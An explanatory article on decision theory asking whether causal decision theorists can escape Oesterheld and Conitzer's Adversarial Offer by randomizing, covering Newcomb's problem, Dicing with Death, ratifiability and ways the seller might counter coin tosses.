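# Can causal decision theorists escape the Adversarial Offer by randomizing?

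## What is the Adversarial Offer, and why does a causal decision theorist accept it?

The Adversarial Offer is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose under uncertainty. A seller who is fairly good at predicting a buyer's choices offers him two closed boxes at a dollar each. She has arranged their contents so that whichever box he takes will probably be empty. He knows this and is free to decline. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) argue in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that he will still buy a box if he follows causal decision theory, which they consider probably the most popular version of expected utility theory.

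### Newcomb's problem and the missing loss

The offer derives from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A being that has predicted very accurately in the past presents an agent with two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or B alone. Before the agent chooses, the being puts the million in B if and only if it predicts that the agent will take B alone.

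The problem is hard because an act can be evidence of something it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, though the first toss does not influence the second.

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should judge an option by the outcome she would expect if she learned that she had chosen it. Suppose the being is right 99% of the time. If she learns that she has taken only B, she should expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If she learns that she has taken both boxes, she should expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 plus the visible $1,000, or $11,000. She therefore takes only B.

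According to causal decision theory (CDT), she should judge an option by what it would cause, given her beliefs about what it cannot affect. The million is already in B or it isn't. If q is the probability that it is there, taking B alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. CDT therefore recommends taking both, whatever the value of q. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, and 31% towards taking one.

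One-boxers tend to leave richer, and they have long cited this as an argument for their view. Causalists usually reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality, and that one-boxing is irrational however much one-boxers prosper (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Weatherson (2024) raises a related objection in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?* He argues that for almost any pair of theories, somebody can think up a case in which one does better on average than the other, and he gives a case in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

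Oesterheld and Conitzer concede much of this. A problem could pay a bonus to everyone who uses some theory Y, and followers of every other theory would then earn less through no fault of their own. But this method cannot produce a general case in which an agent loses money it could have kept by walking away. Newcomb's problem isn't such a case either. A causal agent who expects box B to be empty will value playing at $1,000 and refuse to pay more than that to enter, so she misses a gain but never ends up worse off than she started.

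In practice, hardly anyone expects to meet the predictor in Newcomb's problem, so a person could think one-boxing is correct, still follow CDT, and lose almost nothing. But when a causal decision theorist voluntarily loses money to someone else, that person has a reason to set up the situation.

### Two valuations of the same box

In the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not take. Both believe her prediction to be 75% accurate, and the buyer knows all the rules. He is risk-neutral, so he cares only about his average winnings. He also has no coin or other chance device whose outcome the seller cannot predict. This last condition matters because a fair toss between the two boxes would reduce her accuracy to 50%.

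The buyer's net result depends on his choice and on her prediction:

| | She predicted B1 | She predicted B2 | She predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| He buys B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| He buys B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| He buys nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An onlooker would expect the buyer to lose money. His box contains money only if the seller mispredicted his choice, which happens a quarter of the time. If he buys B1, such a mistake means he finds $3 in it, whether she expected him to buy B2 or nothing. On average, then, his box holds 0.25 × $3 = $0.75. He paid $1 for it, so he loses $0.25 on average and the seller gains the same amount. A follower of EDT does this calculation before choosing and buys nothing.

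The seller stocked the boxes yesterday, and nothing the causal buyer does today can move the money. He therefore asks how likely each box is to be full, given his beliefs before he learns his own choice. Let p₁ be his probability that she predicted he would buy B1, p₂ that she predicted B2, and p₀ that she predicted neither, so that p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1. Box B1 is full if she predicted B2 or neither, which has probability p₀ + p₂. Likewise, B2 is full with probability p₀ + p₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them must be 50% or more. Buying that box has a causal expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

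Whatever he believes about the prediction, he expects to profit from buying at least one of the boxes. If he is 80% sure that she predicted B1, and gives 10% each to B2 and to no purchase, he expects to lose $0.40 on B1 but gain $1.70 on B2. Expecting to decline doesn't help, because the more confident he is that she predicted a refusal, the more confident he must be that both boxes are full, and the more he expects to gain by buying one.

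In *How does this allow extracting money from CDTheorists?*, an online exchange about the paper, a reader objected that a causal theorist would surely calculate the expected value of −$0.25 and decline. Oesterheld answered that this is the evidential calculation. It uses the 25% chance that a box holds money given that the buyer takes it, whereas a causal theorist uses his unconditional probability that the box holds money. The unconditional probability can be 50% even though the conditional one is 25%. Suppose the buyer thinks he is equally likely to take either box, and the seller's only error is to confuse one box with the other. B1 is then full a quarter of the time when the buyer takes B1 and three quarters of the time when he takes B2, which averages to a half.

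After he has paid, the buyer knows which box he took, and he now agrees with the seller that it is 75% likely to be empty and worth less than a dollar. He could have foreseen this regret. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore aim their argument at what they call orthodox CDT, in which an agent ranks the options by the beliefs he holds before he knows his choice and need not check whether he will still think the choice good afterwards.

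Not every causalist accepts that description. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, defends CDT but sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is right. He prefers a stricter version, on which the chosen option must still have the highest expected utility at the time of choice. Neither buying nor refusing passes that test, which is one reason causalists consider randomizing.

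### How little accuracy the seller needs

The seller needs far less than 75% accuracy, so the scheme is harder to rule out than a defender of CDT might hope. A causal buyer will take one of the boxes, so a seller who stocks one at random will be right about him half the time. Suppose her accuracy is slightly better, at 1/2 + e, and she replaces the $3 with a prize X in the box she expects him to leave.

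The buyer still thinks at least one box has an even chance or better of holding the prize, so he buys whenever X/2 is more than $1, which means X is above $2. The seller hands over the prize only when she is wrong, which costs her (1/2 − e) × X on average. She profits as long as this is less than the $1 she takes in, which means X is below $2/(1 − 2e). Any prize between those two limits works. At 75% accuracy the upper limit is $4, so the original $3 prize is within the range. At 55% the limit is about $2.22, and a prize of $2.10 earns her an average of five and a half cents a sale. The range narrows as her edge e shrinks, but it closes only when e is zero, so a causal buyer is safe from her only if she can predict his choices no better than chance.

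Most people are not good at being unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer point to rock-paper-scissors, which resembles the offer in that each player does best by doing what the other did not expect. They cite an online bot that predicts its opponent's next move from their earlier moves and from data on other players. By October 2020, it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more than it lost, or about 62% of the rounds that weren't ties.

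The rock-paper-scissors bot that Oesterheld and Conitzer cited most likely beats people by exploiting their habits. In *A Rock-Paper-Scissors AI that is too good*, Stanley (2018) played 6,000 random moves against it, and wins, ties and losses each came to about a third. If the bot were using the player's current move to choose its own, it would have beaten random play too. Stanley had found a different bot that did this, because its code took the current move as an input.

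A controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) had 52 students each play 300 rounds against a program for money. The program combined several simple models, each of which predicted the next move from a fixed number of previous ones, and kept switching to the model that had scored best over the last five or ten rounds. It beat more than 95% of the students. Against one student, it had 198 wins, 55 draws and 47 losses. Any of the students could have tied with the program on average by playing at random.

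People may become harder to predict when an opponent is looking for patterns in their moves. In *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026) scored sequences of 300 moves by a measure of complexity that falls when a sequence repeats itself. The highest score among people playing against a random-number generator was 84. When a small group of nine participants played one another, a few of their 216 sequences scored above 84, but most scored below it.

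All of these players left many moves to learn from. A seller who meets a stranger once has much less information, but she needs only a small edge. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives an everyday version in which the edge comes from experience. Someone offers to play you at rock-paper-scissors. You get $6 if you win and pay $5 if you lose. You know from past games that you win 30% of rounds against this person and lose 40%, so a round costs you 0.4 × $5 − 0.3 × $6 = $0.20 on average. You can also decline to play.

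The causal calculation works as it did with the boxes. Whatever you believe about your opponent's next move, the expected values of rock, paper and scissors add up to $1, because each move your opponent might make loses to one of yours, which gains you $6, and beats another, which loses you $5. At least one of your moves must therefore have an expected value of $0.33 or more, so a causal decision theorist agrees to play.

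This ordinary setting also bears on whether the conditions of the offer can all hold at once. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) leaves open whether the Adversarial Offer and other cases that trouble CDT are unrealizable, but people commonly play games against somebody slightly better. The causalist can still insist that a person with exploitable habits is not really following CDT. CDT would then require him to out-think the seller or act randomly enough to escape her. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that hard to accept, partly because a deterministic computer program, whose choices anyone with its code can predict, could then never count as following CDT.

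### Paying to avoid the offer

So far the causalist loses only on average, which leaves him some room to object, because he and the evidentialist disagree about how to calculate the relevant average. A guaranteed loss would be harder to explain away. The original offer already guarantees a loss if the predictor is perfect, because every box the buyer takes is then empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a guaranteed loss without perfect prediction.

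A seller could exploit the buyer's regret by selling him a box and then charging a small fee to undo the purchase. But a buyer who knows this second deal is coming may foresee that he will end up with no box and a fee to pay, and so never buy. The paper therefore puts the extra choice at the beginning.

In the Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will present the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off the Tuesday offer if the buyer pays her $0.20. She has not tried to predict whether he will accept, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

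A causal buyer pays the $0.20 on Monday because he knows that otherwise he will buy a box on Tuesday, even if he can't yet tell which. On Monday he forecasts that purchase as an onlooker would. The box has a 25% chance of holding $3, so he would lose $0.25 on average, which is worse than a certain loss of $0.20. Yet he could have refused on both days and lost nothing.

This is why Oesterheld and Conitzer speak of a Dutch book, a set of deals that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss. By convention, the bookmaker must not know more than the victim, and a seller who has made a prediction does know more. So they have a third party make the prediction, fill the boxes and pass them to the seller, who never looks inside. Others independently described similar cases. Stuart Armstrong described a causal decision theorist who keeps betting against a predictor when he could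 leave. In Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a causal decision theorist buys a side bet while acting and sells it back at a loss immediately afterwards.

A causal decision theorist may reply that an agent can reasonably value the same choice differently on different days. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would pay to commit herself to one box before the prediction is made, but afterwards she takes both. Few decision theorists hold this against her, since in between she has lost her influence over what goes into the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday, before either choice. He changes his valuation only because Tuesday's decision is now the one he is making.

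They say the mistake happens on Tuesday. An agent who followed EDT on Monday, and knew he would follow CDT the next day, would also pay the $0.20. Schwarz agrees that paying is acceptable if you know you are inclined to do something stupid with the boxes. He denies only that CDT, as he understands it, permits the stupid choice. On his version of CDT, the buyer stays undecided on Tuesday. If the seller cannot predict how that indecision will end, the buyer can expect to profit and has no reason to pay on Monday.

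## Does causal decision theory tell the buyer to toss a coin?

If the buyer can toss a fair coin whose result the seller cannot predict, the offer favours him. He buys B1 on heads and B2 on tails. If she predicted that he would buy one of the boxes, the other holds $3, and he buys that one half the time. He then makes 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average, whereas he loses $0.25 on average when he chooses a box himself. If she predicted that he would buy nothing, each box holds $3 and he makes $2.

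Tossing a coin works for the buyer even if the seller foresees that he will do it, as long as she keeps to her rule for filling the boxes and the way the coin lands is uncorrelated with her prediction. Tossing also has a higher expected payoff than buying nothing, so a follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) would toss the coin too.

CDT also allows the buyer to toss a coin. But it would protect him only if it required the toss, and orthodox CDT does not.

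### Why the coin never wins

To a causal buyer, the toss is worth the average of the two boxes' values, so it is never worth more than the better box. For the buyer who was 80% sure that the seller had predicted B1, the toss is worth $0.65, midway between −$0.40 for B1 and $1.70 for B2, so he buys B2. Weighting the coin towards B2 would only bring the toss closer to buying B2.

The buyer correctly expects the coin toss to make at least $0.50, and an onlooker would agree. But the onlooker would value buying B2 at −$0.25, because the buyer's choice of that box is evidence that it is empty. The buyer overvalues B2, so he chooses it over the coin toss.

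Tossing the coin looks as good as the best alternative only when the two boxes look equally good, and then all three options tie. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a follower of CDT may break such a tie in any way, such as alphabetically. He then takes B1 without tossing the coin, and a seller who knows his habit will have left B1 empty.

The tie breaks if B1 always contains an extra cent. A buyer who thinks the seller is equally likely to have predicted either box then values B1 at half a cent more than the toss, so he buys it. The onlooker expects this to leave him about 75 cents worse off than tossing the coin.

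### Dicing with Death

Arif Ahmed's 2014 paper *Dicing with Death* makes a similar complaint against CDT. In its example, you meet Death in Damascus, and he tells you that he has an appointment with you tomorrow. Death is very good at predicting people. Long ago, he predicted whether you would be in Damascus or Aleppo and wrote down that city as the place of the appointment. If you go to the other city, you live. A merchant then offers, for a small fee, to toss a coin that even Death cannot predict and let it decide where you go.

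Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let x be your probability that Death will be in Damascus. Going to Aleppo is worth 10x, and staying in Damascus is worth 10(1 − x). The two add up to 10, so the better city is always worth at least 5. Tossing the coin is worth 5 minus the fee, so CDT never recommends paying the fee, however small, although the coin would raise your chance of survival from almost nothing to a half. Ahmed concluded from this that CDT is false.

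Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, trace the trouble to a mismatch between what the agent believes and what he calculates. Their agent, Carl, knows that Death predicts perfectly and that he is doomed wherever he goes. Yet when he compares the two cities causally, he treats each as offering about an even chance of escape. He therefore considers it a waste of money to buy a coin that would actually give him an even chance.

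In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu (2018) accepts Ahmed's arithmetic but denies that paying for the coin is the only rational choice. One reason is that you could randomize for free, either in your head or with the coin you were about to hand to the merchant. This removes the fee, but it doesn't help the orthodox buyer in the Adversarial Offer, because his coin was already free and CDT still permitted him to ignore it.

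Lu also doubts that Death could have the powers the story gives him. As you lean towards Damascus, you gain evidence that Death will be there, so you swing towards Aleppo, and then back again, until you are evenly split and something other than your reasons has to settle the choice. If you can't tell which city you will choose, it is hard to see how Death could. Lu argues that statistics on your past behaviour won't help him much, because you have never been in this position before, and that a simulation of your reasoning would only show him that you end up evenly split.

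That last step holds only if the buyer and the simulation break the tie independently. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines a version of the Adversarial Offer in which the predictor simulates the buyer and puts the money in the box the simulation leaves. The agent making the choice could be either the buyer or the simulation. If the two can randomize independently, the best policy is to randomize between the boxes, and the paper's version of CDT recommends it, but if they can't, the agent prefers to take a box deterministically. A simulation that reproduces the tie-breaker as well as the reasoning would show the predictor which box the buyer will take, which Lu says a simulation can't do.

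Lu also tries to explain away the feeling that one ought to pay. Suppose you take a penalty against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of them by reading small movements of the kicker's body. A gadget can randomize the direction of your shot at the last moment, but it leaves a small scar on your hand. You should use it, because it deprives him of the information he relies on. Now suppose that he instead picks a side when you step onto the pitch, then shuts his eyes, and still saves 99% of penalties. Lu thinks the gadget would then scar your hand without helping you score, and that people misjudge Ahmed's case because they confuse it with the first penalty.

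The second penalty seems unlikely to persuade anyone who agreed with Ahmed. If the record is genuine and the gadget is independent of the goalkeeper's guess, players who use it will score about half the time, while those who don't will score about once in a hundred attempts. Lu concedes that a causal agent would do badly against Death if Death's powers were real and free randomizing were impossible, but blames the agent's unlucky circumstances. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer has less of an excuse, since he can refuse both boxes and keep his money.

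### Requiring a choice to survive its own discovery

Some causalists add the requirement that an option be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best by CDT's standard once the agent knows that he will take it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem passes this test, because it gains the extra $1,000 whatever the being predicted.

Without a coin, no option in the Adversarial Offer passes this test. If the buyer knows that he will take B1, he is 75% sure that the seller predicted this, so B1 is worth −$0.25 to him and he would rather have B2, which is worth at least 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25. Likewise, if he knows that he will take B2, he would rather have B1. If he knows that he will decline, he is 75% sure that she has filled both boxes, so buying either is worth at least $1.25, while declining is worth $0.

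Once the buyer knows that he will toss a coin, he has no more reason to think the seller predicted B1 than B2. B1, B2 and the toss are then all worth the same to him, at least $0.50, so he has no better option than tossing. An uneven mix would fail because, if he knew that he would take B1 60% of the time, he would think the seller more likely to have predicted B1, and buying B2 outright would look better than the mix. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that the even mix is the only ratifiable option here, and that it makes money.

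The requirement also works with the extra cent. The buyer adjusts his mix until he is about 50.2% confident that the seller predicted B1, which makes the boxes' expected values equal again.

Harper's *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (1986) gives the classic argument for choosing this way. His rule is to choose the ratifiable option with the highest causal expected value. He admitted that this was radical, because it can exclude the option that CDT would otherwise rank first.

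A game devised by the philosopher Brian Skyrms shows why the rule needs mixed strategies. You may take whatever is under one of three shells, and a very good predictor has placed the money according to which shell she expects you to choose:

| | She expected shell 1 | She expected shell 2 | She expected shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You take shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| You take shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
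| You take shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

If you must pick a shell outright, only the first is ratifiable, so Harper's rule selects it, and it is worth ten cents. If you instead take shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3, and expect the predictor to be divided in the same proportions, each of those shells is worth about $73.33. The mix is then ratifiable too, and Harper's rule selects it over the first shell.

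Harper did not find this dependence on chance suspicious, because game theory also relies on chance. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, choosing at random with the right probabilities guarantees a player a minimum average result whatever the opponent does. Tossing a fair coin between the boxes likewise earns the buyer at least $0.50 on average whatever the prediction, while choosing either box outright could lose him $1.

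He may not even need a coin. Harper drew on Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which an agent shifts a little towards whichever option currently looks better, works out what this shift implies about the prediction, and re-evaluates the options. In the Death case, the process stops when the agent is evenly split between the two cities. He has then, in Harper's phrase, "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". If he had to choose at that moment, he would be equally likely to go to either city.

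All this relies on Harper's explicit assumption that Death can predict which mix the agent adopts but not how it comes out. Harper called cases with no ratifiable option "genuinely pathological" and was content for CDT to make no recommendation in them. A buyer with no independent randomness is in such a case, so Harper's version of CDT recommends neither losing money nor keeping it.

Even a buyer who has the coin may wonder why he should toss it. Once he knows that he will toss it, B1 looks exactly as good as the toss, so he seems to have no reason not to take B1 instead. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, calls a mix of this kind weakly self-ratifying, because a player who expects to use it rates it as highly as the alternatives, but no higher. He finds this strange and doesn't claim to have a full solution. For ordinary games, he suggests that perhaps any mix is rational,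 including choosing one option for certain, as long as the opponent doesn't know which mix the player has adopted.

Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, goes further and rejects the ratifiability requirement. He agrees that the agent shouldn't act on first impressions, which would be like a blackjack player asking for another card before looking at one she has already been dealt. The agent must keep deliberating until his beliefs reflect all the evidence his own inclinations give about the prediction. But if several options then look equally good, Joyce allows him to pick any of them, or any mix.

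The buyer will regret a pure choice, but Joyce doesn't think this regret rules the choice out. Before choosing, the buyer knows that one box is probably the wrong one to take, but not which. He therefore cannot tell whether his regret at taking B1 would be justified, and the value he now gives B1 already allows for the possibility that it would be. Penalizing B1 again for being unratifiable would count the same consideration twice.

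Joyce's version stops the buyer from immediately choosing the box that first seems more likely to contain money, but it doesn't require him to toss the coin. If he reaches an even split and then picks B1 out of unconscious habit, a seller who knows about the habit will profit. If he notices the habit himself, he gains evidence that B1 is empty and has to start deliberating again.

### Staying undecided

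Schwarz is closer to Harper than to Joyce. His stricter version of CDT leaves the buyer undecided at the even split, so something other than the buyer's reasons has to settle the choice. If the seller cannot predict how it will be settled, the buyer makes the same average profit as he would with a coin and does better than an evidentialist who buys nothing.

So the argument depends on which chance processes the predictor can foresee. Schwarz (2017) had already worked through the combinations in *Dicing with death*, a blog post on Ahmed's case. If Death can foresee neither how the coin lands nor how your indecision ends, an undecided causalist scores 5 on average, while an evidentialist who pays for the coin scores 5 minus the fee. If Death can foresee only the coin, the causalist still scores 5 and the evidentialist 0. If he can foresee both, they both score 0. The evidentialist scores higher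 only in the case Ahmed had in mind, where Death can foresee how indecision ends but not how the coin lands.

Schwarz denies that CDT recommends indecision even there. If you are undecided and know that Death has foreseen the outcome, you expect to die, and every other option looks better. If you are sure that you will pay for the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks slightly better, because it offers the same chance without the fee, so no state of mind is stable. Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd, and asks what you would think if tossing the coin meant losing both arms instead of paying a small fee. Once you were confident that you would toss it, you would have a fair chance of surviving with your arms intact by going straight to Aleppo.

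For such cases, Schwarz considers adding a rule that ranks the unstable states by how well you could expect to do in each. This rule ranks deciding to toss the coin first. He says something similar about the Adversarial Offer when the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end. No state is stable there, but he thinks that buying no box is intuitively better than buying one, and if so, the loss disappears. He also allows that the norms of rationality may neither require nor forbid any option.

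The added rule would save the buyer's money, but the causalist would have to concede something to EDT. A buyer settled on B1 can expect to lose $0.25, and one settled on refusing can expect to lose nothing. EDT uses these same figures, so Schwarz would keep CDT for stable choices and use EDT's ranking for the rest.

### Wavering as a way of randomizing

The original offer includes the condition that the buyer has no independent source of randomness. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, the statistician Radford Neal questions whether anyone can impose this condition on a causal decision theorist. His argument, published in August 2026, is about Newcomb insurance, another of Ahmed's cases.

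In that case, an opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected you to take it alone, and in Ahmed's version the transparent box is empty. After choosing one box or both, you must also bet on the prediction. You can bet that it was right, winning $25 if so and losing $75 if not, or bet that it was wrong, winning $75 if so and losing $25 if not. These are the total payoffs:

| Your plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two |
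|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take two, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take two, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |

Whatever the predictor expected, the first plan beats the fourth and the second beats the third. A causal agent who plans both steps together therefore has to choose between the first two. If p is his probability that the predictor expected one box, the second plan is worth $200p − $25, which is more than the first plan's $75 when p is above a half. But as he leans towards taking two boxes, p falls, and taking one looks better. He is in the same position as the buyer choosing between B1 and B2.

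Neal imagines such a person with a display reading "1" or "2" and a button that switches between them. A bell rings when about ten minutes remain, and the number showing when time runs out becomes his final choice, but he can't tell exactly when that will be. Each time he settles on one number, the other starts to look better, so he keeps pressing the button. In Ahmed's version, he spends about half the time on each number. He has no coin, and the rules may even forbid him to randomize in his head, but following CDT makes his choice random anyway. Neal concludes that forbidding randomization here amounts to forbidding CDT.

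This makes the predictor's task difficult. Betting that the prediction was right makes sense only if it is more than 75% accurate. If the final press is independent of the prediction, and the agent thinks each prediction equally likely, he must expect it to be right only half the time. To do better, the predictor would have to foresee when each press will come, which may depend on a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair. Neal thinks that even 80% accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the person's thoughts. Newcomb's problem doesn't require such a simulation, because people who take both boxes seldom waver, so a predictor could do well enough from statistics about different kinds of people.

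Neal says only that it would be interesting to see whether the argument extends to the Adversarial Offer. It would extend most naturally to a buyer like Harper's or Schwarz's, who keeps revising his choice in light of his own inclinations. The orthodox buyer doesn't do this, so a seller who has a good idea of his initial beliefs can predict him without simulating his every thought.

The wavering buyer may not be safe either, because the seller needs much less than 75% accuracy. She doesn't have to predict each change of mind if waverers end up with one box slightly more often than the other. If she learned from earlier customers that 55% of them end up with B1, she could profit by leaving B1 empty every time and putting a little over $2 in B2. Neal himself says that whether any predictor could be accurate enough would be an empirical question if the payoffs of Newcomb insurance were changed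 to require less accuracy.

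## Can the seller still profit from a buyer who randomizes?

A seller who keeps her original rule loses money to anyone who tosses a fair coin, so she has a reason to change it. But the buyer knows the rules, and he would walk away if she left both boxes empty every time. Any change has to make tossing unprofitable and still leave him willing to buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest three such changes, and they argue that every follower of orthodox CDT is vulnerable to at least one, including those who always toss a coin when the boxes look equally good.

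### Emptying the boxes when she expects a toss

The seller's simplest change is to leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin. She can't foresee how the coin will land, but she can predict the decision to toss it as well as any other decision. Suppose she recognizes 75% of tossers. A tosser then gets an empty box three quarters of the time. In the remaining cases, she wrongly expected him either to take a particular box or to decline. If she expected him to take a particular box, only the other one is full, and he picks it half the time. If she expected him to decline, both are full. He loses between $0.25 and about $0.63 on average, depending on how often she makes each mistake.

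The stricter version of CDT, which requires a ratifiable choice, now can't recommend any option. If the buyer knows that he will toss a coin, he expects empty boxes and would rather decline. If he knows that he will decline, he expects full boxes and would rather buy. If he knows that he will take one box, the other looks better, as before. Changing the odds doesn't help, because Oesterheld and Conitzer's rule covers any plan that makes his choice depend on the device, including a plan to toss a coin to decide whether to buy at all.

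It doesn't follow that the seller makes money from him. Harper's theory doesn't determine what he should do in such cases. Under Schwarz's additional rule, which ranks unstable options by how well the buyer can expect to do in each, he would decline and lose nothing.

An orthodox buyer may decline too, because he can no longer be sure that at least one box is full, as the original argument required. If r is his probability that both are empty, his probabilities that B1 is full and that B2 is full add up to at least 1 − r, so the larger of the two is at least (1 − r)/2. With a $3 prize, this guarantees a purchase only if r is below a third. A buyer who is 75% sure that she expected a toss, and divides the rest equally between B1 and B2, values each box at 0.125 × $3 − $1, or about −$0.63, and buys neither. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this. Under the rule, the seller can still profit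 from an orthodox buyer who never tosses coins and knows it, since he has no reason to think that she expected a toss.

A ratificationist could reply that he should be able to randomize without anyone predicting that he will. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that he might as well call cases like Newcomb's problem impossible or irrelevant. That seems right if all he has is a coin, because a coin hides which box he will take but doesn't hide his habit of using coins.

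The seller can leave the buyer without a ratifiable option even if tossing a coin remains profitable. *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (Halpern 2018) describes a predictor who puts $1,000 in either a red box or a blue one, whichever she expects the agent not to take. Choosing evenly at random is then the only ratifiable option. Now suppose she puts the money in the red box whenever she expects him to randomize. There is no fee for randomizing, and an agent who tosses a fair coin still wins $1,000 half the time. But once he knows he will toss it, he has evidence that the money is in the red box, so he would rather take that box outright. If he knew he would take the red box, he would rather take the blue one.

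### Watching for the coin

The seller could watch for a coin toss instead of predicting it. She fills the boxes according to her prediction of which one, if any, the buyer will buy. If she then sees him toss a coin, she removes the money before he opens a box.

This works on the orthodox buyer because CDT tells him to consider the causal consequences of his acts, and tossing the coin now causes the boxes to be empty. If the seller is sure to see the toss, tossing loses him $1, which is worse than declining. He therefore rules out the coin and compares the two boxes as he did in the original offer. At least one of them still appears to offer an expected gain of $0.50 or more, so he buys it and loses $0.25 on average.

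The seller needn't be very observant, because even a small chance of being caught makes tossing a coin worse for the buyer than taking the better box. The toss was never worth more than that box, even without a penalty. If each box has an even chance of being full and she notices one toss in ten, tossing is worth 0.9 × $0.50 − 0.1 × $1 = $0.35, while either box is worth $0.50. The merchant's fee in *Dicing with Death* likewise makes randomizing worth less than choosing directly.

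The ratificationist again has no ratifiable option, since tossing is no longer as good as simply taking a box. Halpern mentions a similar result in game theory: if rock-paper-scissors players must pay even a tiny fee to randomize, the game has no equilibrium. Whatever the opponent's strategy, some fixed move does at least as well as randomizing and avoids the fee, so neither player would randomize. But no two fixed moves are best replies to each other. Harper considers cases like these pathological, but Halpern disagrees, because randomizing takes mental effort. He thinks that a ratifiable option isn't always required and that an agent should do what CDT ranks first, even if the agent regrets it afterwards. The seller in the Adversarial Offer profits from buyers who choose this way.

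A causalist may object that the seller could never tell whether a buyer was choosing at random. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think detecting this is less realistic than predicting his choice, and they imagine a device that detects the brain activity of a person thinking "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". Spotting a coin on the table is certainly easier than predicting a future decision, but randomizing in the head is harder to detect. Neal suggests in *When to take one box, when to take two* that you could let the choice depend on whether the digits of your phone number add up to an even number, which you are unlikely to know before you work it out. The seller would see no coin, but she might know your phone number and be able to work out the answer herself.

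### Raising the prize

Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a scheme that needs no observation. The seller again leaves both boxes empty when she predicts a toss, but the surer the buyer is that they are empty, the more she puts in any box she fills. If he gives probability r to both being empty, he must give at least one box a probability of (1 − r)/2 or more of being full, so a prize above 2/(1 − r) dollars is enough to make him buy. When r is 90%, that is a prize above $20. She hopes that the box he takes will still be worth less than a dollar on average by her own estimate.

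The paper gives no figures for this scheme, and it fails against a buyer who already knows he will toss and correctly estimates how often tossers find empty boxes. Suppose they find them empty 75% of the time. The prize then has to be more than $8 to tempt him. In the other quarter of cases his coin picks a full box at least half the time, so he wins more than 0.125 × $8 = $1 on average, and the seller loses money. Detecting tosses more accurately doesn't help her, because the smallest prize that tempts him is always the one at which his average winnings cover the price. If she never misses a toss, he is certain the boxes are empty and no prize will tempt him. The larger prize also makes tossing ratifiable again.

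The scheme can work on a buyer who isn't sure what he will do. Suppose he knows that he is 90% likely to toss a coin and 10% likely to pick a box outright, with either box equally likely. The seller predicts correctly 75% of the time, whether he tosses or picks outright. When she fails to predict a toss, she is equally likely to have expected B1 or B2, and when she is wrong about an outright choice, she expected the other box. The buyer's probability that both boxes are empty is therefore 0.9 × 0.75 = 67.5%, and each box has a 16.25% chance of being full. If a full box contains $7, each box is worth about $1.14 to him, so he is willing to buy.

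But the box he ends up with is full only 12.5% of the time if he tosses and 25% of the time if he picks, or 13.75% overall. The seller pays out about $0.96 on average and keeps nearly four cents. Any prize between about $6.15 and $7.27 would tempt him and earn her a profit on average. These two limits converge on $8 as he becomes certain that he will toss.

The seller exploits the same gap between the two valuations as in the original offer, and the gap closes once the buyer is certain that he will toss. This is awkward for Oesterheld and Conitzer, because the buyer they had in mind tosses whenever the boxes look equally good. If he knows this about himself and judges the seller correctly, she can't exploit him by raising the prize. She can still exploit orthodox buyers this way if they are unsure how they will break a tie or wrong about how well she can predict them, but she has to know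 what the buyer believes to set the prize.

### Is it fair to punish a coin toss?

In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that a predictor should be allowed to predict only what an agent does. On this view, if the agent randomizes, the predictor may sample his choice any finite number of times. But predicting that he will use a coin and punishing him for it is unfair in the same way as punishing him for following a particular decision theory, because a rule aimed at any theory can make that theory look bad.

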